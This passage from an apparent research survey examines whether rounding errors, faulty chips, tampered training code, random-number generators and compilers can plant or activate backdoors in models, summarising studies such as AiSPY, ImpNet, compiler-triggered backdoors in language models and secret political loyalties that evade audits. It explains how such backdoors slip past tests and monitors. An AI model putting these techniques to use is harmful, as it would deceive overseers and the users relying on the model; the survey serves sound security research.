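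This also explains how the kernel could pass its tests, which use random, well-behaved inputs. When Chen, Dong and colleagues ran FlashAttention-3 on data from a model trained on accurate gradients, its error was no larger than that of NVIDIA's cuDNN. Large errors appeared on inputs designed to cause them, such as the four keys above, and on data from runs in which inaccurate gradients had already made the keys large. Someone could hide a deliberate error in the same way, by writing a kernel that is accurate on random test inputs but inaccurate on a real model's activations.

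A further correction, which restores the zero sum after rounding, brought the gradient errors below 0.4% and matched the final loss of fp32 attention, but increased the time per step by 4.7%. Training with the code that Qiu and Yao released stalled within the first few billion tokens in this setting, so their repair does not work in every setting. Some developers, such as the team behind the language model Kimi K3, avoid part of the problem by keeping the attention output in fp32 during training, which uses more memory.

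### Faulty chips that raise no alarm

Defective hardware offers a second natural experiment. Silent data corruption occurs when a defective chip returns a wrong result without an error message. Such chips are rare, but large training runs use thousands of chips for months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that it had one such event every week or two while training Gemini. It also cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3.

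A newer figure from ByteDance is close to Google's. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million monitored GPU-hours of the company's training. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have about one incident every eight days. Most of the 18 incidents did not trigger the alarms in the training software.

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they failed its tests for silent corruption. They trained the same model at the same time on each faulty machine and on a healthy one. The XLA compiler fixed the order of all operations, and healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference came from the faulty hardware.

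On the worst machine, 2.9% of the numbers in the forward pass of attention were wrong, while on several others fewer than one in 100 million were. Individual numbers could be off by a factor of more than 100, well outside any tolerance. But the gradient as a whole changed little. Even at the worst step on the worst machine, the error was 5.1% of the size of the true gradient.

Ma and colleagues let these errors accumulate in training from scratch. The loss curves from all 15 faulty machines were indistinguishable from the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from those of the healthy run. One machine computed everything correctly until step 450, and its weights also diverged quickly after its first errors.

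This drift between the weights of two runs doesn't show that the errors were biased, or that one of the models is worse. The weights moved apart at similar rates on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues conclude that the errors mainly triggered the divergence, and that the shape of the loss surface then drove the runs apart. If so, ordinary rounding differences between two kernels should have a similar effect.

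A second experiment had similar results. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most models trained on faulty machines scored about as well as the one trained on a healthy machine. Reordering the training data on a healthy machine changed the answers at least as much as training on most of the faulty machines did. On one faulty machine, however, the loss spiked near the end of fine-tuning, and the resulting model got every question in one test wrong.

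Ma and colleagues worked with single machines and fairly short runs. In a large run, one faulty machine contributes only a small part of each gradient, so its errors would have a weaker effect, but they would also affect training for much longer.

### Which errors last

To learn which faults matter, Altenbernd and colleagues later flipped single bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training a 60-million-parameter model for 1,000 steps. Only flips in the exponent, not those in the significant digits, measurably affected the loss. An exponent flip multiplies or divides a number by a power of two. But the final weights differed from those of the undisturbed run whichever kernel they disturbed.

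Of these experiments, the one on the significant digits comes closest to an error within tolerance, and its result is mildly reassuring. But 1,000 steps is a short test, because by the formula above, only a bias larger than about s/32 would overtake the random part in that time. The researchers also had no reason to make their bit flips push the weights in a consistent direction.

Where an error occurs also matters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) corrupted 100,000 numbers at a time in 1% of the training steps of two small language models. Faults in the attention values or the feed-forward layers caused large jumps in the loss, which later training mostly corrected. Faults in the queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Xia and colleagues explain that the later stages of attention dampen such an error within the forward pass,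 but the change in which tokens the model attends to keeps affecting the weight updates. Both FlashAttention failures also developed in the queries and keys.

Even when a fault shows in the loss, engineers can struggle to identify it. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss spiked in some of them, at different steps, and stayed normal in others. The cause was a defective GPU. Engineers there usually suspect a software bug first and may spend weeks looking for one. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the company's defective GPUs, partly because many errors occur only with particular input data.

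The FlashAttention failures show that errors too small for an ordinary test to reject can degrade a model or wreck its training. The errors did not teach a model anything that a person had chosen in any of these cases. The model's keys and inputs determined the direction in which the rounding errors that Qiu and Yao studied accumulated, and on the faulty machines the loss surface largely determined where the weights went. An attacker who wanted a particular behaviour would have to control that direction.

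## Can tampered training software make a model learn a chosen behaviour?

To plant a backdoor through the training software, an attacker must not only introduce a biased error but also recognise the relevant data from numbers alone, know which change in the weights produces the behaviour, and push the weights far enough over the whole run. Researchers have done each of these in at least one experiment, but mostly with interventions much larger than rounding error.

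### Recognising data from numbers

Most kernels receive no tokens, but the activations they work on can reveal the text. *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training* (2025) examines training in which each participant runs some of a model's layers and passes the activations to the next participant. A malicious participant trains a second model on activations from known text, then uses that model to turn other activations back into text.

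A tampered library would have to include such a translator, and the translator would have to fit the victim's model, because every model has its own activations. An attacker who can slip a mark into the training data needs only a short test for that mark, because picking out one marked example is much easier than reading every example.

### Knowing which way to push

A neural network's abilities have no fixed place in its weights. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Two models that start from different random weights therefore end up with similar abilities in different places, and a change that installs a backdoor in one doesn't work in the other. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, is more exposed because it starts from weights that the attacker may already have.

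*Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacker who controlled the second of four equal groups of layers in Llama-3.2 1B, a small Meta model, and saw neither the training text nor the model's answers. Before the run, the attacker trained a copy of the public model to answer dangerous requests whenever a trigger word appeared, changing only the layers it would later control. It then subtracted the original weights from the copy's weights and, during the real fine-tuning on conversations about finance, added the difference to the model's weights in ten parts. The finished model gave safe replies to 80% of dangerous requests without the trigger and to 6% with it. Its loss on held-out text was almost the same as after clean fine-tuning.

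Adding the backdoor gradually also made it more durable. After further safety training it still worked on more than 60% of dangerous requests, while the same training erased a backdoor added all at once. This is worrying because a biased kernel would also work gradually. But the attacker here edited the weights openly, a tenth of the full change at a time.

Statistical monitoring may not catch such an attack. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) placed checkers between groups of layers to compare activations and gradients with their running averages. Across more than 75 attack set-ups, the checkers usually caught the tampering that damaged training most, but could miss weaker tampering. The paper also argues mathematically that undetected tampering hardly affects whether training converges. This offers little protection against backdoors, which can work without affecting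 convergence. The attacks tested aimed only to disrupt training.

### How far small errors could push

The earlier formula for the Adam optimizer gives a rough idea of whether errors the size of rounding errors could produce a change like Ersoy and colleagues'. Over T steps at learning rate η, an average error of b in gradients of typical size s moves a weight by about T·η·b/s if nothing counteracts the movement.

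Suppose the behaviour requires changing a certain weight by 0.001. A fine-tuning run might take 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so b would have to be a tenth of s. Rounding a number once to bf16 shifts it by at most about 0.4%, which is 25 times too little. Training from scratch might take 100,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003, so b would only have to be 1/30,000 of s. Attackers therefore have the most influence when a model is trained from scratch, but that is also when they are least likely to know the direction. These figures are only a guide, because a change spread over many weights might need less from each.

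An error in the weight update itself can be larger without failing a test, because engineers' tolerances can be much wider than the actual rounding error. An extra 0.000001 per step adds up to 0.001 over 1,000 steps. PyTorch's default test for fp32 would accept a per-step error ten times that large, since it allows an absolute difference of 0.00001. The rounding error of an fp32 weight near 0.02 is about a thousand times smaller than 0.000001. The default limit is as large as a whole step of this fine-tuning run, so the test might pass even if the optimizer had not updated the weights at all. Engineers can make the test stricter by comparing the change in each weight and basing the limit on measured rounding error.

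### An altered loss computation

Research on backdoors from training code began with much cruder tampering. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) planted backdoors by altering the code that computes the loss. They called the attack blind because the attacker writes the code in advance and never sees the training data, the run or the finished model.

During training, the altered code copies ordinary examples, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the attacker's labels. It then computes a second loss on these copies and combines it with the ordinary loss it returns. The rest of the training program is unchanged, and the ordinary backward pass trains the backdoor into the weights. The attacker doesn't need to know beforehand in which direction to change the weights, because training computes it at every step. One model backdoored this way counted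 the faces in a photograph but identified particular people when the trigger was present. Another rated every film review that contained a certain name as positive.

At the time, the test suites of three popular PyTorch projects checked only the shape of the loss, meaning how many numbers it contained, and not its value. Comparing the value with an independent computation would have exposed the attack, because the second loss changes it by more than rounding error. The attack also slows training, since each extra loss needs at least one more forward pass. A matrix multiplication kernel could not run that pass alone, because it doesn't have access to the rest of the model, but code that stays loaded in the training process might be able to.

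### Attacks that control only the random choices

Training software makes many choices at random, such as the order of the training examples. In two later attacks, the attacker controls only these choices, and each operation still gives a permitted result.

*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that controls which images a model receives and when, without changing any image or label. To plant a backdoor, the attacker computes the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would produce, then looks for genuine images whose combined gradient is similar. Training on the genuine images then changes the model roughly as the poisoned ones would have. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked on average 91% of the time (±13 points) when the attacker could read the model and 68% (±19 points) when it could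 not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning.

Order matters because each training step changes the point at which the model computes the next gradient. Let A and B be two batches, with gradients ∇A and ∇B at the starting weights, and let H[A] and H[B] be the matrices that describe how those gradients change as the weights move. Training on A and then B changes the weights by approximately

−η(∇A + ∇B) + η²·H[B]∇A,

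while training on B and then A replaces the last term with η²·H[A]∇B. The difference is small, since η² is small. But LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, points out that such terms add up over many steps if the order is consistent, as biased rounding errors do, and largely cancel if it is random.

LeDoux trained a small network on arithmetic modulo 9,973, using 0.3% of all possible sums. When the network saw the training examples in one fixed order, it reached 99.5% accuracy on new sums after 487 passes through the data. A second fixed order took 659 passes. When the examples were reshuffled on every pass, accuracy was only 0.30% after 5,000 passes. A third fixed order, designed to interfere, prevented learning. The task has an unusually regular structure, so the effect may not carry over to ordinary text.

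An attacker who controls only a small part of the data order achieves much less. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, chose the first 100 of the 60,000 training images of handwritten digits and left the others in place. After five passes through the data, accuracy fell only from 95.9% to 95.0%, with one run for each setting. Shumailov and colleagues' attacker, who rearranged the data throughout training, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 90% to about 30%.

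*Dropout Attacks* (Yuan, Oprea and Tan, 2023) confines the tampering to a single operation, dropout. During training, dropout sets a random selection of a layer's numbers to zero, typically half, and scales up the rest, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. The attacker can only choose which numbers become zero. In one experiment, the model's predictions of a chosen class were correct 47.1% of the time, down from 81.7%, while overall accuracy stayed the same. This variant required the attacker to know the correct labels. A crude version that always dropped the first half of each batch lowered accuracy by only three points, so the damage depends on how well the attacker chooses what to drop. None of the variants planted a trigger.

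### Why comparing numbers misses these attacks

Engineers cannot test a dropout kernel by comparing its output with that of a second kernel that draws its own random numbers, because the two would zero different entries and their outputs would differ almost everywhere, even if neither had been tampered with. They have to give both kernels the same list of entries to drop. The outputs then match to the last bit, because the tampered kernel does its arithmetic correctly and the test does not check how the attacker chose the entries. A tighter tolerance would not help, and a rerun with the same list or the same data order would reproduce the tampered result exactly.

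Some low-precision training uses stochastic rounding, which has a similar weakness. The kernel rounds each number up or down at random, with probabilities set so that the average result equals the original number. Either result is valid, so a kernel with a tampered random number generator could bias a gradient without producing any individual number that a test should reject.

The remedy is to use a published random number generator and to fix and record its seed, the short starting number that the generator expands deterministically into a long sequence. A second program can then regenerate every data order and dropout choice and compare them with those of the actual run. Yuan, Oprea and Tan consider the overhead of recording every dropped number too high, but a seed takes up only a few bytes.

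A log of the random numbers themselves would not be enough. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backdoor in which the attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers. It applies to a simple classifier that turns each input x into many features of the form cos(2π(g·x + c)), where g and c are random and stay fixed during training. The attacker picks a secret vector k and draws each g so that g·k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the classifier's answer.

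Goldwasser and colleagues prove that without k, nobody can efficiently tell these g from honestly generated random ones, even with the full model, the training data and the random numbers, unless they can solve a problem that cryptographers believe is hard. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) builds the construction with two ordinary Python libraries and finds no difference from clean models in statistical tests. The tests add little to the proof, since other tests might have found a difference, but the work shows that the attack needs no special tools. Language models train all of their weights, so the construction doesn't directly apply to them.

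The person checking the run must therefore know where the random numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues list three solutions: the checker supplies the numbers, the trainer proves that they were sampled correctly, or several parties generate them together. In the simplest version of the first solution, the checker chooses a seed before training. An attacker who is allowed to choose the seed can try millions and keep the one that suits them best, but this gives them far less control than choosing every number.

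Tampering with a random number generator can also affect a finished model. In *DiffusionHijack*, You, Zheng and colleagues (2026) replaced the generator used by the image model Stable Diffusion, which starts each picture from random noise. When a user entered a prompt the attacker had anticipated, the model produced exactly the picture the attacker had prepared, although its weights were unchanged. *DiffusionHijack* recommends a hardware generator based on quantum effects. In training, such a device would prevent an attacker from predicting the random numbers, but engineers could repeat the run only if they stored all of them.

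### AiSPY: a malicious extension and an outside partner

The AiSPY attack by Rahaman and colleagues is the most direct test of tampered training software so far. It targets a machine learning runtime, the program that carries out a model's operations one after another. Runtimes accept extensions from outside companies to support many kinds of chip, and a malicious extension can use the same official interface.

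The attack needs a partner outside the laboratory, who contributes a few images to the training data, each with a trigger, a false label and a hidden mark. The extension checks the training data for the mark, feeds marked images to the model again in later batches, and enlarges the gradient from those batches. The model learns the link between the trigger and the false label as if the partner had supplied many poisoned images. Later, anyone who adds the trigger to a picture gets the chosen answer.

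Rahaman and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. They used two known kinds of trigger, a visible white patch and a slight warping of the whole picture. The table shows how often the trigger worked after the partner contributed one marked image.

| Dataset | Patch, poisoning alone | Patch, with AiSPY | Warp, poisoning alone | Warp, with AiSPY |
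|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% | 97.2% | 3.2% | 97.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.2% | 94.7% | 1.2% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.1% | 92.9% | 1.2% | 92.0% |

Rahaman and colleagues report this as over 97% on all three datasets, but their figures reach that level only on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than two points. On CIFAR-10, two tools that search training data for poisoned images found at least 96% of them when they made up 2.5% of the data, but neither tool found the poisoned image when there was only one among 50,000.

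Ordinary poisoning looks weaker here than in the work of Shumailov and colleagues. With a tenth of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the patch worked 69% of the time, while they report 99% for a different network on the same dataset. The weaker baseline might exaggerate AiSPY's advantage at high poisoning rates, but it hardly affects the single-image result, where poisoning alone almost never works.

### How far AiSPY answers the question

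AiSPY shows that training software can implant a chosen behaviour, but its changes are far larger than rounding error. By default, the extension repeats each marked image 200 times and multiplies its gradient by five, increasing the image's weight in training a thousandfold. Rahaman and colleagues put the effective share of poisoned data at 20%, although one image in 50,000, multiplied by 1,000, makes 2%. With either figure, an engineer who recomputed an affected step from the original batch would find a difference larger than any sensible tolerance.

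The extension also differs from a kernel in that it acts on the computation graph, the list of operations that make up a training step, and changes gradients after the backward pass has produced them. A single kernel cannot do this, but the CPU code of a library such as cuBLAS could attempt something similar while the library's kernels multiplied matrices correctly. A test that compared only the kernels' outputs would then miss the change, and engineers would have to recompute a complete step to detect it.

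The need for a partner is another limitation, because someone has to get a marked example into the training data and past any filtering. The backdoor tests cover only image classifiers. An image can carry a faint mark across thousands of pixel values, but text is made of whole tokens, which cannot be altered slightly. Rahaman and colleagues expect the method to extend to sound and other continuous data.

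They did test language models, but to leak the settings of a training run. One version taught models of up to 7 billion parameters to answer secret questions with code words. This is a backdoor in a language model, but the extension created it by inserting prepared text, which made up between 5 and 15% of the training data in that phase.

A second version made changes closer in size to rounding error. At the end of training, the extension hid a 14-bit message in the weights by changing each affected weight by at most 0.0000005, which would pass PyTorch's default test for fp32. The partner read the message without error in all 57 runs, because each bit was spread over 1,024 weights and small disturbances cancelled out. An attacker can therefore hide chosen information in coordinated changes that stay within tolerance. But the message had no noticeable effect on the models' output, which a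 backdoor would have to change.

### How little poisoned text is enough

Evidence from data poisoning suggests that an attacker may need very little influence over training to put a backdoor in a language model. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and added documents to the training data that contained a trigger followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size learned to write gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

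We can't convert that percentage directly into a size of numerical error. Suppose a batch of 4 million tokens includes one poisoned document of 1,680 tokens, the average length. The document makes up 0.04% of the text, but its share of the gradient could be much larger. Suppose every token contributes a gradient of the same size, which we can call one unit. If the ordinary tokens' gradients point in random directions, they add up to only about √4,000,000 = 2,000 units. If the poisoned tokens' gradients all point the same way, they add up to 1,680. The document's share of the gradient could therefore be anywhere from tiny to almost half, depending on how the gradients line up. Measuring this share would give a better idea of how large a kernel's error would have to be.

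Poisoned text has another advantage over a fixed bias. The training process computes the text's gradient from the current weights, so the gradient always pushes the model in a direction useful to the attacker, even if the attacker has never seen the model. A precomputed error added by a kernel doesn't adjust to the weights.

The timing of poisoned training also affects how well a model learns a backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Both effects would favour tampered software, since it can act at every step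 until the end of the run.

### More complicated behaviours

Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a state or an insider would probably want something more useful. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained secret loyalties into three Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. When a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit a certain politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

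The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that should have triggered it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that lacked the right conditions and at most 1% of those about a different politician. Auditors who asked the models prepared questions never found it unless they knew which politician was involved, and even then their best method succeeded only 17% of the time.

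This behaviour took far more training than a simple backdoor. A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed response worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples. For the loyalty, Lamerton and Roger showed a model about 48,000 poisoned examples in each run that mixed them with clean data. Limiting the loyalty to the right politician and circumstances also required counterexamples, in which the model refused to help because one or the other was wrong. Without them, the 7-billion-parameter model showed the loyalty in about a fifth of the conversations where it should not have.

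An attacker who tampers with software might avoid part of this cost by training a copy elsewhere and transferring only the change in the weights, as Ersoy and colleagues' attacker did. This would also defeat the defence that worked best against Lamerton and Roger's models, in which a language model rated samples of the training data for suspicious content. It picked out poisoned examples even when they were only about 3% of the total, but there would be no poisoned examples to pick out if the behaviour entered through altered weight updates.

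### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a kernel implanted a chosen behaviour in a language model while staying within ordinary rounding error. In the closest work, Chen and colleagues showed that the small numerical differences caused by compilation can activate a backdoor, but in their attack the attacker prepares the model before anyone compiles it.

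The lack of a published success is only weak evidence that such an attack is impossible. Few researchers may have tried, or some may have failed without publishing. A first test would take little compute, since Ersoy and colleagues needed only a model with 1 billion parameters and a short fine-tuning run.

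## Can a compiler put a backdoor into a model, or activate one?

A machine learning compiler receives a model's whole list of operations and can add to it, which no single kernel can do. A malicious compiler can use this to insert a backdoor into a model. A compiler that hasn't been tampered with can activate a backdoor if someone has set the model's weights so that the compiler's rounding differences trigger it. Researchers have demonstrated both, but only in models that were already trained.

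### Thompson's compiler

The idea of a malicious compiler is older than modern machine learning. Ken Thompson (1984), a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described one in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. The compiler adds a security hole to another program and leaves no trace in anyone's source code.

The attack depends on programmers writing the C compiler in C and using each version to compile the next. The lecture gives a harmless example of how information can survive this process. In C, `\v` stands for the vertical tab character, which has code number 11. To add this notation, a programmer writes 11 into the compiler's source once and compiles it. From then on, the source can define `\v` as `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates it to 11. Every later compiler still contains the number, although the source no longer does.

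Thompson used the same mechanism against `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords:

1. He changed the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiled `login`, it added code that also accepted a password of his choosing. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this.
2. He added another change, which took effect whenever the compiler compiled a new version of itself. It inserted both changes into the new version.
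3. He compiled this source once, installed the result as the official compiler and deleted both changes from the source.

The source code of both programs was now clean, but compiling the compiler's source with the installed compiler produced another altered compiler, which would again add the hole to `login`. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Researchers later developed diverse double-compiling, which uses a second, independent compiler to detect this kind of tampering.

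Thompson added that he could have tampered with an assembler or a chip's microcode instead, and that such changes are harder to detect at lower levels. A tampered version of NVIDIA's assembler, ptxas, could change one kernel while leaving the Triton source and the PTX clean. But ptxas doesn't compile itself, so the tampering would survive a rebuild of ptxas from clean source only if it were in the CPU compiler that builds ptxas.

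The attacker also needs a way to recognise the target. This was easy with `login` because every Unix machine used the same program. Laboratories write their own models, so a compiler can't rely on finding a known training program, but it could look for a widely used kernel such as FlashAttention.

### A compiler that adds a backdoor

Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *ImpNet*, built a malicious machine learning compiler by modifying TVM. Like other such compilers, TVM first represents a model as a computation graph. The modified version adds a few operations that check the input for a trigger. They produce a number t, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If y is the model's normal output and m is the output that the attacker wants, the compiled model in effect returns

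(1 − t)·y + t·m.

Without the trigger, this multiplies y by 1 and adds 0. Floating-point arithmetic does both exactly, so the normal output stays the same to the last bit. A test on ordinary inputs would find no difference, however strict its tolerance. In the experiments, the trigger always worked, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change.

Tests will not include the trigger by accident either, because it is a very unlikely pattern. In text, one version of the trigger is a particular sequence of distances between occurrences of the word "and". Clifford and colleagues give an example with seven distances, each between one and nine tokens, so there are 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, possible sequences. They searched all of Wikipedia for their sequence and found no match. In their demonstration, a model that screens text for harmful content flagged a violent threat, but passed a similar threat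 in which the spacing of the "and"s matched the trigger.

Someone who knew this style of trigger could still try all 4.8 million sequences. The image version has too many possible triggers to try. It uses a patch of 10 by 10 pixels that is invisible to the eye. Each pixel has three colour values, and each value either equals a base colour or differs from it by the smallest possible step. That makes 300 yes-or-no choices, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

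Clifford and colleagues describe three ways in which such a backdoor could reach its victims:

- **A precompiled model.** Users download a model that someone else has compiled, as they do with most phone apps that contain one.
- **A compiler binary.** Users install a compiler without checking that it matches its source code, or send their model to a company that compiles it for them.
- **A contribution to an open compiler.** An attacker offers the project support for a new chip, or a new optimisation, and hides the backdoor code inside it.

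Auditing the compiler's source can stop only the last of these. Even then, someone has to read it line by line, because automatic tools look for programming errors such as buffer overflows, and the backdoor code contains none.

### Where tampering can enter and where it shows

The *ImpNet* paper also maps the route from raw data to a running model, marking 24 places where an attacker could insert a backdoor and 24 where a defender could look for one. The table groups these places by stage and shows what a defender would find if the compiler had inserted ImpNet.

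| Stage | Places to insert a backdoor | Places to look | What shows if the compiler inserted ImpNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 6 | 7 | Nothing |
| Model design | 1 | 2 | Nothing |
| Training and weights | 6 | 4 | Nothing |
| Compilation | 5 | 4 | The added operations, if the defender can read the compiler's source or its intermediate code |
| Running the model | 6 | 7 | Some extra machine code, and wrong outputs when the trigger is present |

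The extra machine code is hard to identify. Clifford and colleagues examined a compiled language model with Ghidra, a tool that turns machine code into readable code. The program's overall structure had not changed. It had several tens of thousands of lines, and one function of about 12,000 lines had grown by about 600. The names of three added functions were a clue, but an attacker who distributes a precompiled model could remove those names. Clifford and colleagues think a defender could find the backdoor this way only with precise knowledge of the attack.

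They also consider running every input twice, once with a little random noise added. The noise would destroy the trigger, so the two outputs would differ sharply. This doubles the computation needed to run the model, and an attacker could design a trigger that survives the noise. Another option is to compile each layer separately, so that the compiler never has both the model's input and its final output. The attacker would then have to make each layer pass the trigger on to the next. A kernel library such as cuBLAS has the same limitation, since it handles one operation at a time.

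The map covers only compilation for use. According to its caption, compilation for training "also has attack vectors", but the paper doesn't test any. In principle, the same kind of conditional operation could be added to a training step, altering the gradient only when a marked example appeared. AiSPY did something similar through a runtime extension. Every step without a marked example would match an untampered one exactly, so an engineer who recomputed a few randomly chosen steps would probably find nothing wrong.

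### An honest compiler and a prepared model

Chen and colleagues' attack works with an official, unmodified compiler. The attacker publishes a model, which the victim downloads, tests and then compiles. The trigger has no effect before compilation, but afterwards it makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer.

Ordinary rounding differences between the original and the compiled model are far too small to change a clear prediction, so the attacker uses an activation function to enlarge one of them. Activation functions are simple operations that neural networks apply between layers. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged.

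Suppose a value in an early layer is below 4.9 for every ordinary image. For images with the trigger, it is 5.000000 in the original model and 5.000002 in the compiled one. The attacker changes the layer so that it subtracts 5.000001 before the activation function. The trigger now produces −0.000001 in the original model, which ReLU turns into 0, and +0.000001 in the compiled model, which ReLU leaves unchanged. If the later layers multiply the result by a million, they get 0 in the original model and 1 in the compiled one. The attacker then trains those layers to give the chosen answer for 1 and the normal answer for 0.

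The real attack uses many such numbers. Its trigger is a small patch in the corner of the image, which the attacker optimises to produce unusually large values in the early layer. A program then searches for thresholds that separate the compiled model's response to the trigger from everything else. It first looks for thresholds that work for 95% of images and lowers that requirement if it finds none. The search is easier because the patch is the same in every image, so the numbers that depend only on the patch, and their rounding errors, are also the same.

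Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with three compilers (`torch.compile`, TVM and ONNX Runtime), on a CPU and on a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's answer about as often as chance. After compilation, it did so 96.6 to 100% of the time, and more than 99.8% of the time in 32 of the 36 settings. The paper's abstract rounds this to 100%. On ordinary images, the original and compiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time. Accuracy was up to three points lower than in a clean model, a drop that a victim without a clean copy could not have noticed.

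Four backdoor detectors gave the uncompiled models about the same scores as clean ones, which is unsurprising because the trigger had no effect before compilation. The attack also worked on two small language models that classify text, BERT and RoBERTa, where the trigger succeeded 99% of the time after compilation.

The attacker can choose which compiler activates the backdoor. One version worked 99.8% of the time under `torch.compile` on a GPU and no more often than chance in the other five settings, including `torch.compile` on a CPU. A victim could therefore test the model with several compilers and still miss the one that activates it.

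### Triggers that nobody planted

Chen and colleagues also looked for compiler-activated triggers in 100 of the most popular image models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and found them in 31.

These triggers are much weaker than a planted backdoor. The search alters an image until the model's top two answers are almost tied, then checks whether compiling the model changes the answer. If it does, the search replaces the less important pixels with random values as long as compilation still changes the answer at least 80% of the time. The remaining pixels are the trigger, and they tend to cover a large part of the image. The attacker also can't choose the answer freely, because compilation only swaps two answers that the model already scored about equally. The result shows that models can have these weak points without anyone tampering with them, not that 31 popular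 models contain backdoors.

### The same model on a different GPU

Near-ties are more dangerous when the attacker can create them. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, altered image models so that they gave different answers for the same picture on different NVIDIA GPUs. The attack works on one picture that the attacker chose in advance, rather than on any picture containing a trigger pattern.

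The GPUs give different results because their libraries select different kernels. Möller and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 equal products whose exact sum is 1. An A100 computed 0.99999994 and an H100 computed 0.99999905.

The attacker first trains the model until its two leading answers for the chosen picture are almost tied, while changing the weights as little as possible. For one of the models, this alone made two GPUs disagree in 56% of attempts. The attacker then tries hundreds of slightly different versions of the model until one makes the GPUs disagree. The attacker creates some versions by flipping five bits in the weights and others by reordering the weights, which would change nothing in exact arithmetic but changes the rounding. With both methods, the success rate rose to 96%.

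The attack was tested on three models and five GPU set-ups, and for almost every pair of model and set-up it succeeded in about 94% of attempts or more. The median altered model kept 99.8% of its original performance. The attack mostly failed with more than four pictures at once.

The attack failed completely in only one case. Möller and colleagues compared a whole A100 with an A100 that software had divided into smaller virtual GPUs. For ResNet-18, the two gave identical bits, and the attack never worked. For the other two models, dividing the GPU changed some of the last digits, which was enough for the attack to work.

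### Language models

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2027; first released in May 2026) extended the compilation attack to seven language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor works only when the prompt contains a trigger word and the model runs on an optimised version of its software.

The method resembles the attack on image models. Many language models contain layers with a gate, a set of numbers that control how much of each signal passes through. The gate's activation function largely suppresses negative numbers and passes positive ones. The attacker runs prompts with the trigger through the original and the compiled model and finds a direction in which the gate's inputs consistently differ. The attacker then edits 200 rows of one gate matrix near the end of the model, so that the trigger mostly produces negative numbers in the original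 and positive numbers in the compiled version, and trains the later layers to respond to that difference. Up to the edited layer, the internal values of the two versions remain almost identical.

The amplification matters because when Wang and colleagues only trained the models to behave differently once compiled, without editing the gate, some models learned to ignore the trigger. Others gave the attacker's answer whether or not they had been compiled, so an ordinary test with the trigger would reveal it.

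The tests covered sentiment classification, medical decisions, robot instructions and software tool use. With `torch.compile`, the trigger produced the attacker's answer 85.1% of the time on average, compared with about 11% before compilation. Converting the models to 8-bit integers gave 95.4%, but this changes the arithmetic far more than a compiler does. When models prepared for `torch.compile` ran in vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, the average fell to 55.3%.

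These rates exaggerate the effect of compilation, because every task offered only two answers and choosing at random would give the attacker's answer 50% of the time. Some unmodified models already preferred that answer. The original Llama-3.2-1B, for example, gave it for every medical question with the trigger. The gap between the compiled and uncompiled versions is a better measure. It is large on average, but for Qwen3-8B on medical questions, compilation only raised the rate from 45% to 70%. Wang and colleagues used 80 test questions per task, ran each setting once, and measured which of two words the model preferred, not what it wrote freely.

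They also tested three defences against the `torch.compile` version. The table gives averages over all models and tasks.

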